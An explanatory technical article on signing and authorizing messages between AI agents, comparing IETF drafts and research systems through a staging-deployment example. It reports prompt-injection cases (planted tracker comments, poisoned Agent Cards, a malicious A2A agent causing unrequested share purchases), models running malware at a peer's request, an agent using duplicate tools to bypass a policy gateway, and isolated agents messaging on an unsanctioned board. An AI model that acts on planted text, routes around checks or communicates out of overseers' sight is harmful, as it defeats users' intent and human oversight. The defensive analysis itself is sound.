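The recipient rebuilds this text from the request and verifies the signature over it. If an attacker changes 418 to 419 and leaves the digest alone, the hash of the body no longer matches the digest. If the attacker also replaces the digest, the signature check fails. The deployment agent's code has to check both the digest and the signature, as with an envelope that carries only a hash of its body.

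The last line lists the parts that the sender signed, and the signature covers this list too, so an attacker can't remove an entry. But a sender can leave out the digest and still produce a valid signature, so the recipient needs its own list of parts that every sender must sign.

WIMSE is writing such a list for programs that call each other. According to Kasselman and colleagues, it requires the sender to sign the method, the request target, a digest of the content and the Workload Identity Token, among other parts. They note that the request target is usually only the path and query, so the host name is protected only if the sender signs it separately. If both deployment agents accept instructions at `/tasks` and the planning agent hasn't signed the host name, an attacker can redirect the request from one to the other. The token's audience would then be the only signed field that could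 stop the attack.

Recipients may also sign their responses, but the WIMSE draft doesn't require it. At the group's July 2026 meeting, a participant asked whether attackers could exploit this by stripping the signature from a response. According to IETF notes, Yaron Sheffer, who also co-wrote the guidance on JWTs, answered that requiring a signature is a configuration setting for each deployment. A planning agent that doesn't require one could accept a forged report that the deployment succeeded.

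A gateway can add headers that the signature doesn't cover, but verification fails if it rewrites the path or the body. Verification also fails if the instruction moves from a web request into a queue, because the recipient no longer has the HTTP request it needs to check the signature. WIMSE Proof Tokens are more portable. Kasselman and colleagues consider the format suitable for queues such as Kafka, although the specification so far defines only how to attach the tokens to HTTP requests.

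The WIMSE method that signs the body therefore works only for web requests, while the one that could follow a message through a queue leaves the body unsigned. For a queued instruction, the planning agent can put the instruction and the issuer's token in an envelope and sign the whole envelope with the key named in the token. The deployment agent can then see which permissions the issuer granted and detect any change to the text. However, the token has to remain valid for as long as the instruction waits. If an instruction with a five-minute token spends an hour in the queue, the token will have expired when it arrives, and the planning agent will have to send the instruction again with a new one.

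### The IETF's draft for AI agents

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues describes how to combine existing standards and doesn't define new protocols. Its July 2026 version, the last before WIMSE adopted the draft, lets developers choose whether agents use mutual TLS, Proof Tokens or HTTP Message Signatures as proof.

WIMSE is continuing the work as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, the draft's term for everything a company needs to manage its agents' identities and permissions. This includes naming the agents, issuing their credentials, authorizing their requests and monitoring what they do. An AIMS might be a single product or several systems working together.

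In the July version, every agent must have exactly one identifier in the WIMSE format and a credential that ties the identifier to a key. An OAuth access token names the agent in `client_id` and the user in `sub`, and recipients must consider both when deciding on access. (The sample token for build 418 names the agent in `act` instead, as token exchange does.) If a user approves an action in the agent's own interface, the agent still needs a grant from the issuer before proceeding. Otherwise the recipient would have to rely on the agent's claim that the user had agreed.

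The draft developed quickly. *AIP*, the paper on the first of the two designs called AIP, quotes the authorization section of an early 2026 version as "TODO Security". By July that section had ten parts. Minutes of a June WIMSE meeting (IETF, 2026) record that Sheffer strongly supported taking on the work but complained that the text felt like a "shopping list of standards". His main concern was that it didn't make clear how the WIMSE and OAuth parts fit together.

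A developer could follow the July version with either Proof Tokens or HTTP Message Signatures, but only HTTP Message Signatures would reveal the altered build number in the instruction about build 418. A list of permitted methods would be more useful if it stated which attacks each one stops.

WIMSE then adopted the draft, and its status page from 9 September lists the Kasselman and colleagues version as replaced. The supporting standards were still unfinished. August and September messages in the IETF (2026) mailing-list archive show that the HTTP signature draft had reached last call, the working group's final review, and that Proof Tokens were on their third version. On 1 September, a participant started a discussion about tying OAuth-authorized calls to a tool call's exact arguments. For the deployment, those arguments would include the build number.

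*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups at the November 2026 IETF meeting in San Francisco. The groups discussed whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Flanagan reports no decision on the AIMS draft.

The answer affects what proof of possession establishes. Suppose the company runs three copies of the planning agent, which share one `client_id` but have separate key pairs. The `client_id` shows which software is calling, and the key fingerprint shows which copy. If an attacker takes over one copy, the issuer can refuse to issue tokens for that copy's key and let the other two keep working. This requires the issuer to keep a record of which key belongs to which copy. Flanagan also raises the case of an agent that creates a subagent for part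 of a task, where it is less clear what the recipient needs to know about either agent.

### SAGA and tokens issued by the recipient

Researchers have built several systems that combine central control with direct messages between agents. The results for the three systems below come from their designers.

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) gives the recipient the job of issuing tokens. It is designed for agents on people's own devices, such as a calendar agent that arranges meetings with other people's calendar agents. A central service called the Provider keeps a register of users and agents. It puts agents in contact with each other but doesn't carry their messages.

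Suppose that Alice's calendar agent wants to contact Bob's:

1. Bob has already registered his agent with the Provider. He has set a policy on who may contact it and uploaded a supply of public one-time keys.
2. Alice's agent asks the Provider for Bob's agent. If Bob's policy allows the contact, the Provider returns the agent's address and one of the one-time keys.
3. The two agents use that key to compute a shared secret.
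4. Bob's agent creates an access token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. It encrypts the token with a key derived from the shared secret, and sends it to Alice's agent.
5. Alice's agent includes the token in each message, which it sends directly to Bob's agent over TLS.

When the token runs out, Alice's agent returns to step 2.

Step 3 is a Diffie-Hellman exchange. With B again a fixed point on an elliptic curve, Alice's agent has a long-term secret x and a public key X = xB. Bob's agent has a one-time secret y, and the Provider hands out the matching public key Y = yB. Alice's agent computes xY and Bob's computes yX, which gives both the same result:

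xY = yX = xyB

The Provider knows X and Y but can't work out xyB from them, so it can't read the token.

Bob's agent issues the tokens that it later checks, so it doesn't need an issuer's public key. Bob controls access through the number of one-time keys and the limits on each token. If he allows Alice's agent ten keys, and each token permits 50 requests, her agent can send at most

10 × 50 = 500 requests

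before he has to provide more keys. If Bob withdraws permission, Alice's agent gets no further keys, but its current token works until it expires or reaches its limit. Shorter limits reduce that delay and increase the number of visits to the Provider.

Syros and colleagues consider attackers who register their own malicious agents and attackers who take over a genuine agent through a website or tool it uses. They allow that the Provider may be curious about the traffic, but assume that it follows the protocol and that nobody tampers with its registers. An attacker who controlled the Provider could give Bob's one-time keys to agents Bob had banned, so SAGA still depends heavily on a central party.

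SAGA also assumes that agents have public internet addresses and connect to each other directly, and it relies on TLS to prevent alteration and replay. Its threat model therefore excludes the attacker who changes 418 to 419 at a gateway. A company that put a gateway or a queue between SAGA agents would need to add a signature over each message.

The researchers checked the protocol with ProVerif, a program that analyzes a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. Such proofs assume the cryptography is unbreakable and apply to the design, so an error in the code could still let an attacker in. The researchers also ran agents in different parts of the world on three tasks: scheduling meetings, submitting expense reports and writing together. They used several language models, some on the device and some in the cloud, and report minimal overhead and no effect on how well the agents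 did the tasks.

SAGA requires an authenticated human user to register each agent, so that agents can't register others without supervision. This suits a calendar agent that a person installs once, but it would be impractical for an orchestrator that creates dozens of single-task subagents a day.

### AIP's chained tokens and timings

In *AIP*, an agent can create a subagent without registering it anywhere. The subagent's identifier is `aip:key:ed25519:` followed by its public key, so recipients have nothing to look up. They learn who controls the subagent from a delegation signed by an agent they already recognize, since the identifier alone doesn't establish this.

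Long-lived agents have identifiers based on web addresses, such as `aip:web:jamjet.dev/agents/research-analyst`. The address leads to a document that contains the agent's public keys and an Ed25519 signature over the document's canonical form. According to *AIP*, this signature reveals tampering even if an attacker has compromised the web domain. That is true if the attacker edits the document without a valid key. But an attacker who controls the domain can also publish a new document with a new key and sign it correctly, which recipients can detect only if they have an earlier copy or a pinned key to compare with.

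AIP has two token formats. The compact format is a JWT for a single step, with added claims for a spending limit and the maximum number of delegations. The chained format uses Biscuit, an existing type of token that consists of signed blocks. For the staging deployment, a chain could look like this:

- Maria signs the first block, which gives the planning agent permission for release-2291, a spending limit, a maximum of three delegations and an expiry time.
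- The planning agent adds and signs a second block, which passes a narrower permission to the deployment agent and states the purpose.
- The deployment agent adds a third block for the database agent.
- The agent that finishes the work may add a last block with a hash of the result and the cost.

Each block can narrow the permission from the one before, and verification fails if a block would widen it. With token exchange, the deployment agent would have to request a new token from the issuer at each step. AIP lets the agent delegate while the issuer is offline, but this also means the issuer can't refuse the delegation.

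The signatures in the chain cover the permissions but not the instruction, so an attacker could change build 418 to 419 unless a block made the permission valid only for build 418. Biscuit's policy language seems expressive enough for such a limit.

*AIP* gives these measurements:

| What was timed | Result |
|---|---|
| Verifying a compact token, Rust version | 0.049 ms |
| Verifying a compact token, Python version | 0.189 ms |
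| Added time for an MCP tool call over HTTP | 0.22 ms |
| Added time for a task with several agents, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 ms |

The last row makes it possible to compare AIP's cost with the time that the models take. The 2.35 milliseconds were 0.086% of the total, which implies that the task lasted

2.35 ms ÷ 0.00086 ≈ 2,700 ms

or about 2.7 seconds. In that test, making the identity checks ten times faster would have saved about two milliseconds.

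Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to a chained token, so five delegations add less than two kilobytes. Verifying a chain of that length took less than a millisecond. These figures are for keys kept in ordinary software. Sambrook and Sovio measured 350 milliseconds for a signature with a TPM, which is about 150 times AIP's entire overhead in the test with several agents.

In the security tests, AIP rejected all 600 attack attempts, which fell into six categories. Only the chained format caught attacks in two of the categories: delegating more often than the token allows, and evading the audit record. The total of 600 is weaker evidence than it appears, because a signature check gives the same result for every forgery of the same kind. The strength of the result depends on whether the six categories, which the system's designer chose, include the attacks that a real opponent would choose.

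The same caution applies to the paper's comparison with earlier work. It rates ten other approaches on seven properties, and only AIP has all seven. One of the properties is working across MCP, A2A and HTTP, which many of the others were not designed to do.

### aiAuthZ and messages from users

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) applies signatures to an earlier step, when a person gives an agent an instruction, and doesn't authenticate messages between agents. It is a gateway between the agent and its tools, and it runs on a machine the agent has no credentials for.

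Maria's software signs every message she sends with an HMAC, using a secret key that she shares with the gateway. The HMAC covers the canonical form of her user identifier, the session identifier, a hash of the message, a nonce and the time. The gateway runs its checks in the same order as plexd. It first checks the time against a 300-second window, then verifies the HMAC, and finally checks and records the nonce in a single operation.

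A verified message becomes the session's active message, and the agent must quote its identifier in every tool call. The gateway then looks up what Maria may do. Its policy can restrict which tools she may use and the arguments in each call, such as file paths, web addresses and message recipients.

If an attacker changes Maria's message from "get build 418 onto staging" to "get build 419 onto staging", the hash no longer matches and the gateway rejects it. But nobody signs the tool call that follows. If a planted instruction leads the model to request build 419, the call still carries the identifier of Maria's genuine message, and only a rule about build numbers would stop it. Kodathala acknowledges that identity checks don't limit an injected instruction that runs with the current user's authority.

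To find out how far models protect themselves, Kodathala gave 15 of them eight attack scenarios. Most came from records of a two-week exercise in which 20 researchers attacked live agents. Each model faced each scenario five times, and one dangerous tool call in the five runs counted as a failure. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused in all eight scenarios, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused in only three. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused in four. Altogether, models attempted the dangerous call in 44 of 116 combinations of model and scenario. (One model completed only four scenarios.)

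The gateway blocked all 44. The setup made this almost certain, because the caller was not the owner and the policy let only owners use the dangerous tools. Kodathala makes this point too, and argues that the benefit is getting the same outcome whichever model a company uses.

A smaller comparison, of nine cases from the exercise, gives better evidence about the signatures. The full gateway blocked the attack in all nine, while a version that checked only the arguments of tool calls blocked four. In the other five, the attacker posed as the owner and used a tool in a way the owner was allowed to, so the arguments looked normal. Without a way to identify the requester, this version could only permit the action for everyone or for no one.

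A third version, modeled on AIP's delegation tokens, blocked none of the nine. Kodathala doesn't consider that a flaw in AIP, which is meant to work alongside a policy engine. The comparison also used simplified imitations of the other systems' rules rather than their software.

Kodathala tested banking tasks from AgentDojo in which the attacker's text ran with the user's own authority, and the signatures made no difference. The gateway's rule allowing payments only to known recipients blocked seven tool calls that would have served the attacker. It also blocked a genuine first payment to someone new, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 100% to 80%. The two models had resisted every attack without the gateway, so on these tasks it reduced usefulness without lowering the attackers' success rate.

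The gateway took between 0.006 and 0.030 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1.1 to 12.5 seconds for a model call. The gateway times don't measure how long signing takes, because Kodathala describes the measured work as evaluating the policy and writing two encrypted database records. They also seem very short for two database writes, so they may leave out part of the work.

Because the gateway shares every user's key, an outsider who distrusts the company wouldn't accept the gateway's log as proof. Kodathala suggests public-key signatures for companies that need such proof.

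The tests with real agent software revealed a simpler weakness. When Kodathala left the software's own shell, file and web tools enabled alongside the gateway, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. The suggested remedies are to switch off the duplicate tools, put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, and keep passwords for other services on the gateway so that an agent that bypasses it can't log in to them.

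## What does a valid signature leave unproved?

Suppose Maria asks the planning agent to deploy build 418 to staging. The agent first checks the public issue tracker for reported problems. An attacker has posted a comment there claiming that build 418 corrupts databases and that the release team has gone back to build 401, the one with the security hole. The planning agent believes the comment and sends "deploy build 401 to staging".

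The planning agent's signature on the envelope is genuine. The recipient, times, identifier and task number are correct, and the planning agent has permission to deploy to staging. All nine checks pass, so the deployment agent installs a vulnerable build that Maria didn't ask for.

### Four statements about one message

It is easy to take "the signature is valid" to mean "the message is fine", but that combines four statements, each of which needs its own support:

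| Statement | What supports it | Is it true of the request for build 401? |
|---|---|---|
| This key signed the message | The signature | Yes |
| The named agent composed it | Good reason to think that only this agent can use the key | Yes |
| The agent was entitled to ask | The token's scope and the recipient's own rules | Yes, if they allow any build on staging |
| The request serves what the user wanted | Nothing in the nine checks, unless a permission names the build | No |

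The second statement can be false if a thief has the key, or if the control plane signs in the agent's name. The agent may also have changed since the company approved it. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) points out that an agent's certificate normally stays valid when the agent acquires a new tool, such as a web browser. Zhou proposes adding a hash of the agent's full list of tools to the certificate, so that any change to the list makes the certificate unusable until a person or organization approves it again. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so a vendor could change the code without changing the hash.

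Zhou also wants recipients to be able to check that the declared model produced a message. Without special hardware, a verifier can run the model again on the recorded input and compare the outputs. If n such checks all pass, the share of outputs that could have come from something else is at most

ε = 1 − α^(1/n)

where α is the risk of error that the verifier accepts. With α = 0.05 and 100 checks, ε is about 3%. But models don't always repeat themselves exactly, and in Zhou's tests of nine models their consistency varied by a factor of 5.8. Rerunning the planning agent's model probably wouldn't reveal the attack on build 418 either, since the same model would read the same comment and might well make the same mistake.

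Somebody has to write the rules that the third statement depends on. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares an identity layer for agents to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers made requests to agents that belonged to other people. The agents complied with most requests and in one case disclosed 124 email records. They refused only when a request looked openly suspicious, such as one for their configuration files. Verifying the requesters' names would not, by itself, have given the agents the missing rule about who may read the owner's email.

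No signature supports the fourth statement. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) uses the term "honest but vulnerable" for an agent that does not intend to work against its user but can mistake planted text for instructions. The planning agent is one of these. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes a similar attack on a group of shopping agents. When a checkout page returned an error, one agent looked for a solution and found a forum post with a false fix that involved uploading the user's session data. It passed the advice to the other agents, and they began to follow it too.

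An attacker who works this way doesn't need access to the connections between agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds the same pattern in three earlier studies, in which the first compromised agent spread the harmful text through its ordinary messages. If those agents had signed their messages, every signature would have been valid.

### Do models obey other agents more readily than users?

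The deployment agent's model could still refuse a harmful request that passes the checks. How reliably it would refuse depends partly on how models treat messages from other agents.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tried to get 18 models that were current in July 2025 to install malware on a test machine. They wrote six versions of the malicious prompt and ran each up to three times. A model counted as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once.

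| Where the request came from | Vulnerable models |
|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 |
| A document that the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent, which had read such a document | 18 of 18 |

The researchers conclude that models bypass their safety training when a peer agent asks. Only Llama 4 strictly fits that claim, because it refused the user and obeyed the peer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the document but obeyed both the peer and the user. The other 15 models failed all three tests, so the main finding is that most models of that period would run malware whether the request came from a user, a document or a peer agent.

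The requests were also worded differently. The user's prompt and the document contained pressure, such as demands to act immediately, while the peer agent just passed on the command. Llama 4 may have refused the user because the prompt sounded suspicious and obeyed the peer because the command looked routine. The experiment can't show whether the wording or trust in other agents explains the result.

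In a follow-up test, Lupinacci and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a more limited tool, intended only for testing network connections. The user or the document could still mislead all three into misusing it, but none ran the malicious command when it came from a peer. They extracted the network address they needed and ignored the rest. With a more flexible tool, the attack through a peer worked on all three again.

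Newer models behave differently in some respects. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two coding agents that can hand work to cheaper sub-agents. Claude Code used Opus 5 as the lead agent and Haiku 4.5 as the sub-agent, while Codex used GPT-5.6 Sol as the lead and GPT-5.6 Terra as the sub-agent. The agents had to answer 180 questions about fictional events from a folder of files containing the correct record and one or more forgeries. The table shows how many answers followed the forgery.

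| Product and forgery | Lead model reads the files | Weaker model reads the files | Lead model relies on the weaker one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 |
| Codex, a false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 |
| Codex, five forged documents | 99 | Not tested | 122 |

When the sub-agent was as strong as the lead model, the errors almost disappeared, so delegation alone didn't cause them. In Claude Code, the lead model always noticed signs of forgery when it opened the five documents itself, but the weaker sub-agent's reports mentioned those signs in only 96 of 180 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, in the last row of the table, adopted the false answer in more than half of the runs where it read the files itself, which weakens the paper's general claim that strong models are nearly immune when they do so. The counts are approximate,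 because repeated measurements of the same fact disagreed 13% of the time.

Whether a model believes a message also depends on how the message arrives. Wang and Mannby gave models an identical false report in two ways. The models adopted it in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as a sub-agent's result, but in only 18 of 39 when it arrived as a message from a peer. In a separate simulated test, a peer's unsupported claim never made Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol abandon a correct answer, although it swayed Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38% of cases. Forged documents swayed Opus 5 in 91% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in all of them.

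The strongest current models therefore don't seem to believe other agents just because they are agents. They are much more likely to believe something that looks like evidence, such as a sub-agent's report. But Wang and Mannby tested false facts, not harmful commands, so their results neither confirm nor overturn the 2025 finding about malware.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) includes a single case closer to a harmful command. GPT-5.6 Sol was coordinating sub-agents, one of which was working for the attacker. Over three sessions, a user asked the model to add a harmless rule to its memory file, extend the rule to skip permission checks, and then display a protected system file. The model did not read the protected file, but the rule about skipping checks stayed in its memory, where it could affect later sessions.

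In another of Wang and Mannby's tests, five models combined reports from other agents without seeing the original record, and repeated a misled agent's error in 751 of 757 cases. When they could see the record, they made no errors in 780 trials. These results suggest a precaution for the deployment agent, which could look up build 401 in the company's release records before installing it, instead of relying on the planning agent's report.

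### A genuine agent that means harm

The planning agent is honest, but an agent with valid credentials can also be malicious from the start, especially when it belongs to another company. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this twice using A2A. In both demonstrations, a user talks to a financial assistant, which delegates a request for market news to a research assistant run by the attacker.

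A2A lets two agents exchange several messages within one task. In the first demonstration, the research assistant used this to ask harmless-looking follow-up questions. The financial assistant answered them and gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research assistant added instructions of its own before it returned the news, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news summary.

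The research assistant didn't need to impersonate anyone, so the signatures on all its messages would have been valid. Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself. It recommends signed Agent Cards to guard against impersonation but acknowledges that they can't stop an attacker from subverting a trusted agent. For sensitive actions such as a share purchase, it recommends asking the user to confirm through a separate channel that the model can't influence.

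The demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it works, because the article doesn't give the number of attempts. Unit 42 had not seen the attack in real use when it published the article on 31 October 2025.

Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) shows that a malicious agent can put instructions in its Agent Card that another agent's model may follow when it reads the card to plan its work. A signature on the card doesn't help if the attacker publishes and signs it. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) cites a study in which an outside agent used ordinary language to get an internal tool to perform sensitive operations, without breaking the protocol's rules or gaining extra permissions.

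### What authentication still achieves

Authentication still makes this kind of attack harder. Without it, the attacker could have written to the deployment agent directly and chosen every word of the instruction. Instead, they had to find a page that the planning agent would read, write something the agent would accept as true, and hope that it sent the request they wanted.

Authentication also lets the company limit what a misled agent can do. The planning agent is allowed to deploy only to staging, so the deployment agent would have refused to put build 401 on the live service. If the token had named build 418, the deployment agent would have refused to put build 401 on staging too. The limits have to be narrow to be useful, like the rule about payment recipients in Kodathala's tests of aiAuthZ.

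After the incident, the signed envelope shows whose credential was used, so investigators can start with the planning agent's logs and look for what it had read. They can also cut off that agent and leave the other 99 running. Zhou's proposal includes a signed record of what each agent received and sent, with each entry linked to the previous one by a hash, which would help investigators find where the planted text entered. The envelope identifies the planning agent as the sender, but that agent was a victim of the attack, so it would be a mistake to stop the investigation there.

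### Checking a request against the user's task

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system that tries to prove more than who sent a request. A server accepts a request only if it follows from the task the user signed. Unlike a permission fixed in a token, this check also works when nobody knows a detail, such as an amount of money, until the work is under way.

The paper's main example is such a case. A user tells an agent: if the balance of my Citi credit card is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase bank account. The system then works as follows:

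1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive a copy.
2. Each bank's own language model translates the text into a short program. Ordinary code reduces this program to a description of the request that the bank should expect, which the paper calls a slice.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi replies with $1,200 in a signed envelope, which also states that the number is the result of looking up this user's balance.
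4. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $300 and attaches Citi's envelope.
5. Chase checks the request against its slice and makes the payment if they match.

PAuth's envelopes differ from the message envelopes described earlier, because each holds a single value and the calculation that produced it. Chase's slice looks roughly like this:

```
let bal = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", bal / 4)
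```

Chase verifies Citi's signature, sets `bal` to 1,200, confirms that this is more than 1,000, and calculates

1,200 ÷ 4 = 300

The amount and recipient both match, so the payment goes through. If planted text had led the agent to request $301, or to send the $300 to someone named John, the request would not have matched, and Chase would have asked the user whether to allow that exact payment. The agent also can't invent a higher balance, because it can't forge Citi's signature.

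A similar arrangement could have protected staging. Suppose Maria had signed the task "deploy the newest build that has passed its tests to staging". The test server would sign the value 418 along with the query that produced it. The deployment agent's code would then find that a request for build 401 didn't match and would ask Maria.

#### What the system assumes

PAuth treats the agent as untrusted, but it relies on several other assumptions. The user must see the real text of the task and review it carefully before signing. Connections must use TLS. Each server must report its own data accurately, so Citi could still cause a wrong payment by reporting a wrong balance. Each server's language model must also translate the task correctly.

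That last assumption gives a language model a limited role in the security decision again. The model reads only the signed task and descriptions of the available tools, so text planted on a web page can't reach it. Sharma and colleagues argue that a bad translation would nearly always block a legitimate request rather than allow a harmful one, which would have to match the faulty slice by chance. Their argument is less convincing if the agent and the server use the same model, since both might misread a task in the same way and the wrong request would then match. They avoid this problem by assuming that the task is unambiguous.

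The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, mostly based on AgentDojo, and on 634 requests that departed from those tasks, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and stopped all 634 wrong requests, referring them to the user. But the researchers had first rewritten the vague tasks. With the original wording, only 71 tasks went through without a question to the user. The other 29 left out details or referred to information stored elsewhere, such as in a file.

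An agent can reduce the number of questions by filling in the missing details before the user signs. If the task mentions "the third address in my contacts file", the agent can insert the actual address and highlight it for the user to confirm. A misled agent could insert the attacker's address at this step, and the only protection is that the user might notice.

PAuth works best for tasks that a server can turn into exact steps in advance. When a value depends on a language model's judgment, the server can't predict it and has to ask the user. An instruction like "find out why the tests are failing and fix it" would probably lead to a question at nearly every important step. The servers also read the whole task, which some users may not want.

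Sharma and colleagues leave two further problems to the servers. Citi's balance might change between the lookup and the payment. An agent might also replay an approved request from another session, so servers still need replay checks. The translation costs an average of 0.2 to 3.8 US cents per task for each server, depending on the model.

Like the signature checks, PAuth covers only requests that reach a participating server. Neither reveals what agents send each other outside approved channels. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.
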